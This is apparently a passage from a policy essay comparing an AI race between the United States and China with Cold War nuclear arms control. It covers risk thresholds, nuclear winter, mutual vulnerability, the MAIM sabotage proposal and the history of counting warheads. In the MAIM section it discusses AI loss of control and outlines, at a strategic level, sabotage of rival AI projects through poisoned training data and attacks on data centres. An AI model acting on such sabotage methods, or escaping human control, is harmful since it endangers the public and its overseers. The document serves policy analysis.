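Both governments will prefer mutual restraint to cheating as long as their estimates of the risk are above the threshold, even if one believes 12% and the other 40%. The worse the disaster, the lower the threshold. If the harm were 10,000 instead of 1,000, cheating would stop being worthwhile at about 0.9%, so the government that believes 2% would also want to hold back if its rival did. The superpowers dreaded nuclear war so much that they may not have needed to agree on its odds.

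The example leaves out a lot. In a real race, the danger might grow when both sides hurry. Hatz describes a more detailed model by Stafford and colleagues, in which closely matched competitors are especially dangerous and spending on safety can increase the risk by encouraging governments to deploy less mature systems. Safety research can have a similar effect in the simple example. If both governments believe *p* is 12% and new research persuades them that it is only 5%, each now gains by cheating, so an agreement would be harder to keep even though the technology has become safer.

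Real governments also contain officials with different estimates, and they rarely put a number on the danger. The surveys of researchers don't show what Trump or Xi believes. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, think the major powers are unlikely to reach a multilateral agreement on AI until they share an understanding of what would make it stable and why collective restraint would benefit them. If that shared understanding requires scientists to settle their disputes first, an agreement may take a long time. But governments have sometimes had to respond to a danger while scientists were still arguing about it.

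### Nuclear winter

In 1982 the atmospheric chemists Paul Crutzen and John Birks pointed out that fires started by a nuclear war could put enough smoke into the air to block much of the sunlight. Five American scientists, Richard Turco, Brian Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Carl Sagan, then calculated how the smoke would affect the climate. Their paper, published in *Science* in December 1983, became known as TTAPS, after their initials.

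To calculate how much sunlight would reach the ground, the scientists had to assume how many cities would burn, how much soot each fire would produce, how high the soot would rise and how quickly rain would remove it. In their main case, a war of 5,000 megatons, temperatures in the middle of the continents fell to between −15°C and −25°C, even in summer. They found that an attack of 100 megatons might have nearly as severe effects if aimed at cities, because cities contain so much that burns.

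At the end of October, before the paper appeared, Sagan described its findings in *Parade*, a magazine that came with Sunday newspapers, and presented them at a conference in Washington that had a satellite link to scientists in Moscow. Vladimir Aleksandrov and Georgiy Stenchikov, of the Soviet Academy of Sciences' Computing Centre, had run their own model and also found severe cooling.

The Soviet result made it harder for either government to dismiss nuclear winter as enemy propaganda. It was a weaker scientific check than it looked, because Aleksandrov and Stenchikov had adapted an American climate model and made similar assumptions about the smoke, so a mistake in those assumptions would have affected both results. Their model did improve on TTAPS in one important way, by representing the atmosphere in three dimensions. The American team had treated it as a single vertical column, without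 winds or the warming effect of the oceans.

Later models with more realistic winds and oceans gave milder results. In 1986 Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider, of the National Center for Atmospheric Research, argued in *Foreign Affairs* that summer temperatures would fall by about 10 to 15°C, which was closer to a nuclear autumn than a winter. Cooling on that scale could still ruin harvests and starve enormous numbers of people, but human extinction looked very unlikely. The TTAPS scientists retreated from their most severe estimates in 1990. The next year Iraqi troops set fire to hundreds of oil wells in Kuwait. Sagan had warned that the smoke might disrupt harvests in Asia, but most of it stayed too low to affect the climate far away.

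Scientists still disagree about nuclear winter. Since 2007 a group that includes Stenchikov has used modern climate models to argue that the cooling could last for years, while scientists at the Los Alamos nuclear laboratory have argued that a regional war would put much less soot into the upper atmosphere. The forecasters in FRI's tournament were also divided. Some thought that a war between India and Pakistan could cause a catastrophic nuclear winter, while others doubted that even a global war would. One team said that most of the research came from people who had campaigned for arms control, and that it was hard to tell whether frightening models had led them to campaign or their campaigning had influenced the models.

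There is some evidence that the idea of nuclear winter influenced leaders. In a February 1985 interview with the *New York Times*, Reagan mentioned nuclear winter and compared it with a 19th-century volcanic eruption that had brought snow in July. In 2000 Gorbachev told the journalist Mark Hertsgaard that American and Russian models of nuclear winter had been a great stimulus to act. The idea was also clearly relevant to policy, because if a country's own bombs could set off a nuclear winter, it could ruin itself by attacking, even if the enemy never fired back.

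The evidence that nuclear winter research did not shape arms policy is at least as good as the evidence that it did. Reagan had rejected the idea of winning a nuclear war before he could have read any of the research. Gorbachev was speaking 15 years after taking office, and he had other reasons to want fewer weapons. In March 1985 the Pentagon told Congress in a report that nuclear winter was a serious possibility, but that it strengthened the case for existing policies, including new weapons and missile defence research. Sagan thought the danger might begin somewhere between 500 and 2,000 warheads and wanted both arsenals cut below that level, but the INF Treaty left the two countries with tens of thousands.

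The theory of nuclear winter probably strengthened the resolve of two leaders who already wanted to reduce their arsenals. There is little sign that it persuaded anyone who did not, as the Pentagon's report shows. Disputed science can therefore influence states, but in this case it seems only to have reinforced a course they were already taking.

Governments also had less need to resolve the dispute over nuclear winter than they have to resolve the one over AI risk. Even if Thompson and Schneider were right and Sagan was wrong, a nuclear war would still have destroyed both the United States and the Soviet Union, so their leaders had reason to avoid one whichever model they believed. A government that accepts LeCun's estimate of AI risk instead of Hinton's may see no reason for restraint.

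## Mutual vulnerability and the hope of winning

A government that expects to win a contest has little reason to bargain over it. In the nuclear arms race, victory became hard to believe in once each superpower had a second-strike capability, meaning that enough of its weapons could survive an attack to devastate the attacker in return. American planners called the certain damage from this retaliation "assured destruction". In the 1960s the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, set the standard for it at killing between a fifth and a quarter of the Soviet population and destroying half of Soviet industry.

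The United States could meet this standard with only a small part of its arsenal. Alain Enthoven's office at the Pentagon calculated that 400 one-megaton warheads would kill about 30% of the Soviet population and destroy 76% of Soviet industry. Another 400 would raise the deaths to 39% but add only one percentage point to the industrial damage.

It is also very hard to destroy every enemy missile before it can be fired. Suppose an attacker has an independent 95% chance of destroying each one. Against 20 missiles, it has about a 36% chance of destroying them all. Against 100, the chance falls to 0.6%, and on average five missiles survive. In a real attack the chances would not be independent, because a successful strike on the enemy's command system might disable many missiles, and a fault in the attacker's own guidance might spare many. But a leader would still be risking several cities on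 a plan that nobody could rehearse.

In a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, the political scientist James Fearon describes how nuclear weapons changed conflict between great powers. Before them, a war resembled a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually won. Conflict between nuclear powers resembles an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, so the side that cares more about the outcome can hold out against a stronger opponent. Although North Korea has a tiny economy and far fewer warheads than the United States, its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion.

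A state that cannot expect to defeat its rival has to go on living with it. It therefore gains from measures that make accidental war less likely, and from limits on expensive weapons that would bring it no closer to victory. It may still behave recklessly in a crisis, because the side that seems more willing to take risks gains an advantage.

### From monopoly to parity

Only the United States had atomic bombs between 1945 and 1949, but its planners doubted that the bombs alone would win a war. In May 1949 a military committee led by General Hubert Harmon estimated that bombing 70 Soviet cities would cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30% to 40%. The committee did not think this would force a surrender or stop the Soviet army from overrunning Western Europe. The terms of the Baruch Plan suggest that the United States nonetheless thought its monopoly was worth keeping.

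For about two decades after the first Soviet nuclear test, the United States had nuclear superiority. At the time of the Cuban missile crisis, it had about 200 land-based missiles that could reach the Soviet Union from American soil, while the Soviet Union had a few dozen that could reach the United States from Soviet soil. The United States was also well ahead in bombers and missile submarines.

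Kennedy wanted to know how much this lead mattered. On 12 September 1963, five weeks after the test ban was signed, he asked his military advisers whether American losses would be unacceptable even if the United States attacked first. General Leon Johnson said they would. Kennedy asked whether this meant the two countries had reached a nuclear stalemate, and Johnson said it did.

The superpowers were vulnerable to each other several years before they reached parity. By about 1970 the Soviet Union had overtaken the American total of 1,054 land-based long-range missiles, although the United States still had more warheads. The American lead did not prevent the hotline and the test ban, which did not limit existing arsenals, but it probably ruled out a freeze on launchers until the Soviet Union caught up.

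The 1968 treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons came after the superpowers became mutually vulnerable but before they reached parity. In a 2025 RAND Corporation report, which Hatz summarises, Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the treaty had to wait for mutual vulnerability because only that gave both superpowers an interest in stopping others from getting the bomb. A possible reason is that a government that hopes to win may want nuclear-armed allies. The Soviet Union helped China's bomb programme in the 1950s, and Washington considered sharing nuclear forces with NATO. Once a war would ruin both superpowers, each new nuclear state added to the danger because it could start one.

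The dates fit this argument but do not prove it. Moscow stopped helping China in 1959, and in 1961 the United Nations General Assembly unanimously approved an Irish resolution calling for a treaty of this kind. So both superpowers could see the danger while the United States was still far ahead. China's first test, in 1964, and the dispute over West Germany's access to nuclear weapons may explain the delay just as well as mutual vulnerability does.

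Boudreaux and colleagues draw a lesson for AI that is easier to defend. They argue that a country cannot expect rivals to see a proposal as fair if it locks in that country's technological lead. China would object for this reason to an agreement that froze AI development while American companies were ahead.

### Keeping both sides vulnerable

The United States and the Soviet Union were already vulnerable to each other's missiles, and the ABM Treaty of 1972 committed them to remaining so. Each country promised not to build a missile defence covering its whole territory. It could protect its capital and one field of missile silos, with no more than 100 interceptors at each site, far too few to stop an attack by more than a thousand missiles. The treaty also banned the development and testing of defences based at sea, in the air, in space or on vehicles, any of which could have been expanded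 to cover the whole country.

In 1974 the two governments reduced the limit to one site each. The Soviet Union kept its defences around Moscow. The United States put its site at a missile field in North Dakota, but shut the defences down in 1976 after a few months of full operation.

The obligation ended in 2002, when the United States withdrew from the treaty, saying it needed defences against smaller hostile states. Fearon thinks the withdrawal, together with Russian worries about American missile defence, probably contributed to Russia's work on weapons that can get around such defences. One of them is Poseidon, a self-steering, nuclear-powered torpedo with a nuclear warhead. Russia's response supports the reasoning behind the treaty, since one side's attempt to become less vulnerable led the other to look for new ways to threaten it.

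China has less experience with this kind of agreement. The Quincy Institute, an American think tank, notes that China and the other nuclear powers usually stayed out of the American and Soviet limits on existing arsenals and kept smaller forces. The statement in Shenzhen that a nuclear war cannot be won is close to an admission that the United States and China are vulnerable to each other, but it does not oblige either country to stay vulnerable.

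### Whether Washington accepted vulnerability

Several scholars doubt that the United States ever accepted the stalemate that Johnson described to Kennedy. Brendan Green and Austin Long have used declassified records to argue that the country spent the later Cold War looking for ways to destroy Soviet nuclear forces before they could be used. The US Navy tracked Soviet missile submarines, engineers made American warheads accurate enough to hit hardened silos, and intelligence agencies worked on finding mobile missiles. Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argue more generally that a country can lose its second-strike capability as an enemy's technology improves. In 2006 they modelled an American surprise attack and concluded that it would have a good chance of destroying all of Russia's long-range nuclear weapons.

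Official policy partly supports them. Nixon disliked the doctrine of assured destruction even though he signed the ABM Treaty, and in 1974 he approved planning for more limited nuclear attacks. In 1980 President Jimmy Carter signed a directive that put more emphasis on attacking Soviet military forces and leaders.

This evidence makes it hard to argue that Washington gave up on victory before it negotiated. But an armed force that prepares to win a nuclear war may still expect disaster, and governments want plans in case deterrence fails. No president chose to start a nuclear war in the hope of winning, even those who had large advantages. The superpowers could probably reach agreements because their leaders doubted that they could win without unbearable losses, even while their defence organisations kept trying to improve the odds. If so, an AI agreement would not require Washington or Beijing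 to give up hope of winning, but each would have to be unsure enough of winning to want some protection in case it failed.

### Common loss and dominance

Loss of control is the closest thing in AI to mutual vulnerability, since a system that nobody could stop might harm both countries no matter who built it. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy adviser who also contributed to the collection, argues that neither government would gain if its rival's AI escaped human control. He makes a similar point about security against theft. Each country might occasionally like to break into the other's nuclear command system, but Brundage thinks each would generally prefer the other's system to be secure.

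Dominance has the opposite effect on incentives, because the winner gains the power that the loser fears. The same project could lead to either outcome, depending on whether its builders kept control of it. A government that trusts its own engineers may therefore see a chance to win where its rival sees only danger.

A nuclear attacker had to fear retaliation no matter how well it built its missiles. With AI, a government that worries about loss of control can tell itself that its own laboratories are more careful than the other side's, and conclude that it had better finish first.

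In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang worry that this reasoning could lead officials to accept a chance of 10% or more of losing control. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation; Eric Schmidt used to run Google; and Alexandr Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. They compare this attitude with the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", and contrast it with a story from the Manhattan Project. When physicists worried that the first atomic test might ignite the atmosphere, Arthur Compton set the highest acceptable risk at three in a million. But Compton was weighing the loss of the planet against a single test, and Germany had already surrendered by the time it took place. Officials who think they are losing a race are likely to accept a higher risk.

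The history of arms control is discouraging. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* finds no clear example of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. The ABM Treaty is consistent with this, because a state that gave up missile defences could still rely on its own missiles to deter an attack, whereas it is hard to think of a substitute for superintelligence.

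American policy has also leaned towards winning. The National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP) describes the United States as publicly committed to winning a race that it sees as economic and technological. NIPP cites the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which would have governed exports of advanced chips, as an example of a rule removed for the sake of speed. The Commerce Department decided to rescind it two days before it was due to take effect.

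### What the winner of an AI race could do

Dominance is more tempting if an AI lead could overcome nuclear deterrence, and Hendrycks and colleagues think it might. They suggest that advanced AI could locate missile submarines and mobile land-based launchers, or provide a missile defence good enough to prevent retaliation. A state with any of these capabilities could have what they call a strategic monopoly, leaving its rivals at its mercy.

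Fearon is sceptical. He allows for very capable artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most kinds of mental work at least as well as people. But he points out that intelligence does not remove every practical obstacle. Disarming a nuclear power would require thousands of sensors, weapons and people to work correctly at the same time, in an operation nobody could test beforehand. The defender could add decoys, choose routes at random, or disconnect its command systems from outside networks. If the oceans did become transparent, the United States, Russia and China could move their missile submarines to Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai. If missile defence became nearly perfect, a desperate state could smuggle bombs into its enemy's cities.

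Fearon's argument is strongest against a sudden military victory. He says less about a winner that becomes overwhelmingly rich or can quietly influence another country's politics. He also concedes that a machine able to control minds would defeat most of his countermeasures, though he considers this fanciful. Some of the countermeasures would themselves be frightening. If nuclear powers hid bombs in each other's cities, they would preserve mutual vulnerability but greatly increase the risk of accident or theft.

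If leaders accepted Fearon's view, they would see less to gain from winning and less to fear from losing, and would find it easier to slow down, but they may not accept it. Karl Mueller, another contributor, argues that leaders' beliefs about AGI matter more for deterrence than its actual capabilities. A government could still attack if it wrongly thought a rival was about to make its nuclear weapons useless.

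The superpowers took well over a decade to learn that both were vulnerable, and in the meantime they went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. The political scientist Sarah Kreps thinks the most dangerous period in AI will likewise come before AGI arrives, while governments are unsure what their rivals can do and assume the worst. She therefore argues that faster development could be safer, provided governments can see enough of each other's progress, for example through published test results and estimates of computing power. She also hopes AGI could help by simulating how a crisis might unfold, so that rivals come to expect similar consequences from the same act.

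Brundage thinks speed is the problem. He argues that companies already cut corners on safety to compete, and that the balance between countries could shift in weeks or months, whereas Cold War governments had years to develop deterrence, diplomacy and confidence-building measures. A state that saw its chance to act disappearing might attack first.

Kreps and Brundage disagree partly because they expect different timetables. Kreps assumed in 2025 that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away, while Brundage expected computers to do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027. A long period of uncertainty is therefore a bigger worry on her timetable than on his. Her proposal also depends on transparency, which she admits is a Prisoner's Dilemma, since a state that reveals its progress may lose out to one that hides it. And transparency would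 calm the two sides only if it showed them that neither could win. Everyone knew who had the bomb in 1946, but that did not lead to an agreement.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks and colleagues propose that rivals could make victory unattainable by threatening to sabotage each other's most dangerous AI projects. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction (MAD), the usual name for the nuclear stalemate. They think MAIM already describes the position of the leading AI powers, although it would need careful maintenance. Their argument has five premises:

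1. A rival's superintelligence would threaten a state's survival whether the rival controlled it or not.
2. The state could find out about the project before it was finished.
3. It could disable the project at a price it was willing to pay.
4. The builder could not protect the project well enough to prevent this.
5. Both sides would know all this, so neither would make a serious bid for dominance.

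For the second premise, they say that a single undiscovered flaw in Slack, the office messaging service, or in the iPhone would be enough to spy on most AI companies. For the third, they describe a series of escalating attacks. A state would start with espionage and move on to covert sabotage, in which an insider tampers with training data or hackers make a model worse. They cite Stuxnet, the computer worm aimed at Iran's uranium enrichment programme, as a precedent for such sabotage. After that, the state would turn to open cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or power supply, then missile strikes, and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI.

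A state that gambles and loses under MAD loses its cities, but under MAIM it may lose only a data centre. In an invented example, a government gains 100 from dominance and loses 10 if its project is sabotaged. On average, it gains from gambling if it has more than about a 9% chance of avoiding sabotage. If it stood to lose 1,000, as it might from nuclear retaliation, it would need a chance of more than about 91%. Threatening to attack other targets could bring the loss under MAIM closer to the loss under MAD, but only by making a wider war more likely.

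Another weakness of secret sabotage as a deterrent is that its target may not recognize it. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that training runs are unpredictable even without interference, which helps an attacker hide. But a government that blames a disappointing model on bad luck will not learn that its rival is willing to attack, and may train another.

#### Unclear thresholds

Everyone would recognise a nuclear attack, but it is much harder to tell when an AI project becomes a bid for dominance. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* argues that AI's strategic value is continuous, while acquiring a nuclear weapon is a clear step. A government that attacks early may destroy an ordinary commercial project and start a needless conflict, but if it waits until it is certain, it may act too late.

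Hendrycks and colleagues reply that the threat of sabotage would give states leverage to demand inspections, so that they could tell dangerous projects from everyday services. They suggest that AI inspectors might one day examine a rival's code and report whether it had broken the rules, without revealing its secrets. They also want both sides to agree in advance on what each step of the ladder means. They present MAIM as a way to stabilise the competition "without lengthy treaty negotiations", but these proposals, though sensible, would require much of that negotiation.

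#### Hidden and protected projects

A builder might bury its data centre, hide it or divide the work between several sites. *Superintelligence Strategy* mainly addresses burial. It argues that an underground data centre would take three to five times as long to build, cost several hundred billion dollars and be hard to cool or enlarge. Spies and hackers could still get in, and a rival could sabotage the site during construction. The paper would reinforce these obstacles with an understanding, modelled on the ABM Treaty, that neither side will fortify its data centres.

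This is a reasonable answer as long as the most advanced models need huge facilities that are easy to spot. It works less well against a project spread over many ordinary data centres, and the authors expect that in the far future AI development may become less centralised and need less computing power. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) considers deterrence promising, but warns that MAIM would become dangerously unstable if projects were so resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage that only the threat of missile strikes remained. It also doubts that deterrence could permanently halt AI progress rather than slow it down.

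#### Escalation

A missile strike on an American or Chinese data centre would be an attack on a nuclear power. Hendrycks and colleagues think such strikes would probably be unnecessary, and they want states to improve their cyberattacks to have alternatives. They also recommend building data centres far from cities, as the superpowers did with missile silos, so that an attack would kill fewer people. But the prospect of fewer deaths might also make leaders more willing to order a strike.

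Mueller points out that a victim may be unable to tell who carried out a cyberattack or an assassination, which makes such attacks hard to deter by threatening punishment and could lead the victim to retaliate against the wrong country. He also suggests that, rather than sabotage American projects, China might prefer to let American companies reach AGI first, steal what they learn, and then put the technology to better use. The first premise would then fail, because Beijing would see an American breakthrough as an opportunity and not as a threat to its survival.

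Fearon's argument raises a different problem for MAIM. If a country's nuclear weapons would still protect it from the winner of an AI race, the country would be foolish to risk nuclear war by bombing the winner's data centres, and the winner might not believe a threat to do so. The threat is most credible if the country's leaders think superintelligence would make their nuclear deterrent useless or would escape everyone's control.

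Each government would also have to know that the other thought this way. Trump's remark that "whoever wins SI wins" is hard to reconcile with the claim that MAIM is already in force. A president who expected China to disable any winning project would have little reason to think the race could be won.

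## How warheads became countable

A government must know roughly what weapons a rival has to judge whether it would survive an attack or whether the rival is keeping an agreement. In 1960 American intelligence agencies disagreed over whether the Soviet Union would have 200 or 700 long-range missiles by 1963. The United States then had no satellites to photograph the missiles, and the two governments had no agreed way to count them. By the early 1990s the two governments had told each other where their long-range missiles were and how many warheads to assume for each type.

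### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced its first successful test of a missile that could reach the United States. In October it launched the first satellite, Sputnik, and in February 1959 Khrushchev claimed his country had organised mass production of long-range missiles. Many Americans believed the Soviet Union was pulling far ahead and called its supposed lead the "missile gap".

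Washington had little evidence to test Khrushchev's claim. In *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, Bird and Bird list Soviet secrecy, Soviet boasts and the self-interest of the American armed services among the reasons estimates were too high. The services produced most military intelligence at the time and knew it would affect their budgets. The Air Force, which had the most to gain from a large Soviet missile force, forecast the highest numbers.

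US intelligence agencies issued their most important joint forecast in February 1960. *Closing the Missile Gap* (Parkinson and Potter, 2011), a declassified CIA history written in the 1970s, compares that forecast with the number of launchers the Soviet Union turned out to have.

| Middle of | Actual launchers | Joint forecast | Air Force forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| 1961 | 4 | 140 to 200 | 185 |
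| 1962 | 38 | 250 to 350 | 385 |
| 1963 | 91 | 350 to 450 | 640 |

Analysts saw the Soviet Union repeatedly testing its first long-range missile, the SS-6, and understandably assumed that it would deploy the missile widely. But the SS-6 was enormous and could not hold its fuel for long, so Soviet leaders built only a few launchers for it and waited for a smaller missile. A CIA analyst estimated from American experience that a force of 500 missiles would need up to 500,000 construction workers, but nobody could find them. The Air Force replied that the agencies had not looked in the right places.

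That reply was hard to refute, because finding no missiles in one region did not rule out missiles in another. U-2 spy planes had photographed only part of the Soviet Union, and their flights over the country ended when Soviet forces shot one down on 1 May 1960.

Corona, a secret American satellite that returned its film to Earth, made its first successful flight in August 1960. That flight produced more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights. The pictures were less sharp but covered far more ground. The following spring Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the CIA and the British, reported that the missile gap was a hoax that Khrushchev encouraged.

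In a memorandum of 6 September 1961, published by the State Department's Office of the Historian (1961), officials acknowledged that the intelligence agencies' estimates of Soviet launchers for mid-1961 ranged from "a few" to 125. Two weeks later, in *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), the agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25. They had positively identified three missile bases under construction, but thought they had good coverage of only a little over half of the areas where bases were most likely. The Air Force dissented, estimating about 50 launchers.

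The new estimate was still too high, but its forecast was much better. It predicted 75 to 125 launchers by mid-1963, when the Soviet Union had 91, while the Air Force predicted about 250. The new evidence also supported an earlier estimate that the Soviet Union had 250 to 300 launchers for shorter-range missiles, most of them aimed at Europe. Before Corona, American analysts had no good way to tell that they were badly wrong about the longer-range missiles and roughly right about the shorter-range ones.

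### Counting what satellites could see

A warhead sits inside the nose of a missile, and a government can store spare missiles out of sight. A silo, the underground shaft from which a missile is launched, is much harder to hide because it takes a long time to dig and can't be moved. The SALT I negotiators therefore limited launchers, meaning silos and submarine launch tubes.

The text in the Federation of American Scientists' *Interim Agreement* (1972) shows how they turned photographs into a counting rule:

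1. They defined a long-range missile as one that could fly farther than the shortest distance between the north-eastern border of the continental United States and the north-western border of the continental Soviet Union. SALT II later gave this distance as 5,500 kilometres.
2. Neither side could start building more fixed launchers on land for these missiles after 1 July 1972.
3. Each side would check with its own satellites and other national technical means. Neither would interfere with the other's satellites or deliberately hide launchers from them.
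4. Neither side could enlarge the dimensions of a silo by more than 10% to 15%, since a wider silo might take a bigger missile.
5. A joint body, the Standing Consultative Commission, would deal with questions about compliance.

The third rule, under which the Soviet government promised not to interfere with American spy satellites, may have been as valuable as the freeze itself. Twelve years earlier, the Soviets had shot down an American U-2 spy plane.

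The SALT I agreement gave no total for land-based launchers. The Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)* lists 1,054 silos for the United States and 1,618 for the Soviet Union, but the Soviet figure came from American intelligence. The agreement set ceilings of 710 American and 950 Soviet submarine tubes. To reach these ceilings, each side had to retire an older launcher for every tube it added.

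Satellites could not always show what a silo was for. After 1972 American analysts spotted new Soviet silos of an unusual design, which became one of the alleged violations discussed in the Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification*. Soviet officials told the commission that the silos were for controlling launches. American intelligence could see the silos clearly, but it took several years to be satisfied about their purpose, and Washington accepted the explanation.

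### More warheads in the same silos

By the time the two governments froze the number of their launchers, a single missile could carry several warheads, each able to hit a different target, so counting launchers no longer gave the number of warheads. These warheads were called multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles, or MIRVs. According to the encyclopedia entry *SALT Treaties*, the United States developed MIRVs during a year's delay in opening the talks, about five years ahead of the Soviet Union.

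The freeze did not capture the growth in warheads on American land-based missiles. Before MIRVs, each of the 1,054 launchers held one single-warhead missile. By November 1978, 550 of them held the Minuteman III, which carried three warheads, and the other 504 still held single-warhead missiles. The number of warheads had therefore more than doubled, to (550 × 3) + (504 × 1) = 2,154, with no new silos.

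American officials had expected this. The *Special SALT BriefNotes* (1972), written when Nixon and Brezhnev signed the agreement, forecast a rise from about 1,100 to about 2,100 land-based warheads, with no plans for more launchers.

MIRVs also made a first strike look more tempting, at least on paper, even though the number of launchers stayed the same. When each missile carried one warhead, an attacker had to use at least one missile for every enemy missile it destroyed. A missile with ten warheads could threaten several silos at once, and each of those silos might hold ten more warheads.

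### The rules and figures of SALT II

In June 1979 President Carter and Brezhnev signed SALT II, which would have limited each side to 2,250 missile launchers and heavy bombers from the end of 1981. No more than 1,320 of these could be launchers for missiles with several independently targeted warheads (MIRVs) or bombers with long-range cruise missiles.

Satellites could not see inside a missile, so the negotiators now had to find another way to count MIRVs. According to the official history in the Aerospace Corporation's *Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* (2021), they relied on flight tests. Each side could watch the other's tests from a distance and pick up telemetry, the radio signals a missile sends to its engineers. Once a side had tested a missile type with MIRVs, every missile of that type counted as having them, even if some carried only one warhead. Once one launcher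 had held or fired a MIRVed missile, every launcher of that type counted as a MIRV launcher.

These rules overcounted some forces by design so that nobody would need to open a silo. Each side also promised not to encrypt its telemetry when this would make compliance harder to check. The treaty capped the number of warheads on each type of missile, with a maximum of 10 for any new land-based type and 14 for submarine missiles. It banned the Soviet SS-16 because it shared parts with the shorter-range SS-20 and the two would have been hard to tell apart by satellite.

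Bombers posed a similar problem. A plane of a heavy bomber type was exempt from the limit only if it had "functionally related observable differences" showing that it couldn't do a heavy bomber's job. A missing bomb bay might count as such a difference, unlike a different coat of paint.

The two governments also agreed on figures for their own forces. The Federation of American Scientists (1979) reproduces the data for 1 November 1978:

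| Weapons | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Land-based long-range missile launchers | 1,054 | 1,398 |
| Land-based launchers with MIRVs | 550 | 576 |
| Submarine missile launchers | 656 | 950 |
| Submarine launchers with MIRVs | 496 | 128 |
| Heavy bombers | 574 | 156 |

With each launcher counted once, the American total was 2,284 and the Soviet total 2,504. To meet the limit, the Soviet Union would have had to give up 254 launchers or bombers, and the United States 34. The American total included several hundred old B-52 bombers in storage that could not fly missions, so even an agreed number was a poor guide to what a country could use in a war.

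Supplying figures was a large step for the Soviet government, whose negotiators had for years preferred to use American ones. When they handed over their own, the chief Soviet negotiator, Vladimir Semenov, reportedly said that this had repealed 400 years of Russian history.

The data base was meant to ensure that both governments applied the rules in the same way. Washington could check compliance with its own intelligence, without the Soviet figures. But if Moscow had declared 500 MIRVed launchers when American analysts counted 576, either side might have misunderstood the rule, and they could have resolved the discrepancy before anyone alleged cheating.

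The figures also made changes easier to see. When the two sides declared their forces again on 18 June 1979, the Soviet total for land-based launchers was still 1,398, but 608 now had MIRVs, up from 576. Soviet MIRVed land-based missiles then carried between four and ten warheads each. If the 32 added missiles each replaced a single-warhead missile, the Soviet Union had gained between 96 and 288 warheads in less than eight months.

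### Assigned warheads and inspectors

The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), signed in 1991, finally limited warheads as well as launchers, allowing each side 6,000 warheads. Both governments assigned a number of warheads to each existing type of missile and listed it in a memorandum, as the treaty text published by the human rights organisation Equipo Nizkor shows. Officials calculated a country's total by multiplying the number of missiles of each type by its assigned number and adding up the results, rather than by counting the actual warheads.

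Under this method, Russia's 762 land-based missile systems counted as 3,700 warheads in its official data for 1 January 1997. Every heavy missile counted as ten warheads, although some carried only one. Bombers were often undercounted, because a heavy bomber without long-range cruise missiles counted as one warhead however many bombs it could carry. Both governments knew the totals were inexact, but each could calculate the other's total and get the same number the other did.

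START also let inspectors in, which Moscow had resisted for most of the Cold War. The precedent was the INF Treaty, which, according to the Center for Arms Control, Energy and Environmental Studies' *Nuclear Arms Reduction*, was the first treaty to provide for full, detailed data on the weapons and reliable checks on their destruction. Inspectors therefore gained experience with intermediate-range missiles before either side let them inspect the long-range forces on which its survival depended.

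Under START, each government reported the number, types and locations of its weapons, and its rival then checked the report. In a warhead inspection, the visiting team named a base at short notice and chose a missile. The hosts removed the nose cone and covered the warheads to keep their design secret. The inspectors then counted the shapes under the cover to check that the missile carried no more than its assigned number. The two governments exchanged lists of inspectors in advance, and each could object to individuals on the other's list.

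*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) examines whether states could verify rules on the use of AI chips. It finds no known major failure in the systems that checked compliance with the INF Treaty, START and New START. That record is encouraging, though it can't include violations that nobody discovered. Inspectors checked a limited set of declared objects, and satellites made it risky to keep a large undeclared force.

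### What the numbers left in dispute

In a launcher count, a small missile and a huge one each count as one. American critics of SALT complained that this favoured the Soviet Union, whose missiles generally had much more throw-weight (the weight of warheads and equipment a missile can carry to its target). The largest Soviet missile, the SS-18, had roughly seven times the throw-weight of the Minuteman III, so in principle it could carry many more warheads. In 1972 the Soviet delegation would not agree on a definition of a "heavy" missile, so the United States issued its own. SALT II later limited throw-weight as well as numbers.

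But throw-weight was a poor measure of advantage too, because accuracy can make up for explosive power. By the cube-root rule for blast, a warhead that lands half as far from a silo needs only an eighth of the explosive power to do the same damage. American missiles were generally more accurate, at least until the late 1970s, and no agreed formula combined Soviet throw-weight and American accuracy into a single measure.

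American analysts could count the Soviet bombers that NATO called Backfire, but they disagreed about the planes' range. Moscow said that the Backfire was a medium-range bomber for use around Europe and Asia, while some Americans thought it could reach the United States, especially if it refuelled in the air or flew on to land in Cuba. SALT II did not count it as a heavy bomber. Brezhnev gave Carter a separate written assurance about the plane and confirmed that the Soviet Union would build no more than 30 a year, but this did not settle the dispute over its purpose.

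American intelligence agencies disagreed about Soviet intentions before any of these treaties existed. In February 1960 the Air Force's intelligence chief, General James Walsh, objected to the joint forecast partly because he thought Moscow wanted decisive military superiority. Most of the other agencies thought Moscow wanted a strong deterrent and perhaps the ability to strike first in some circumstances. Corona satellite photographs later disproved the Air Force's numbers, but they could not show what Soviet leaders wanted.

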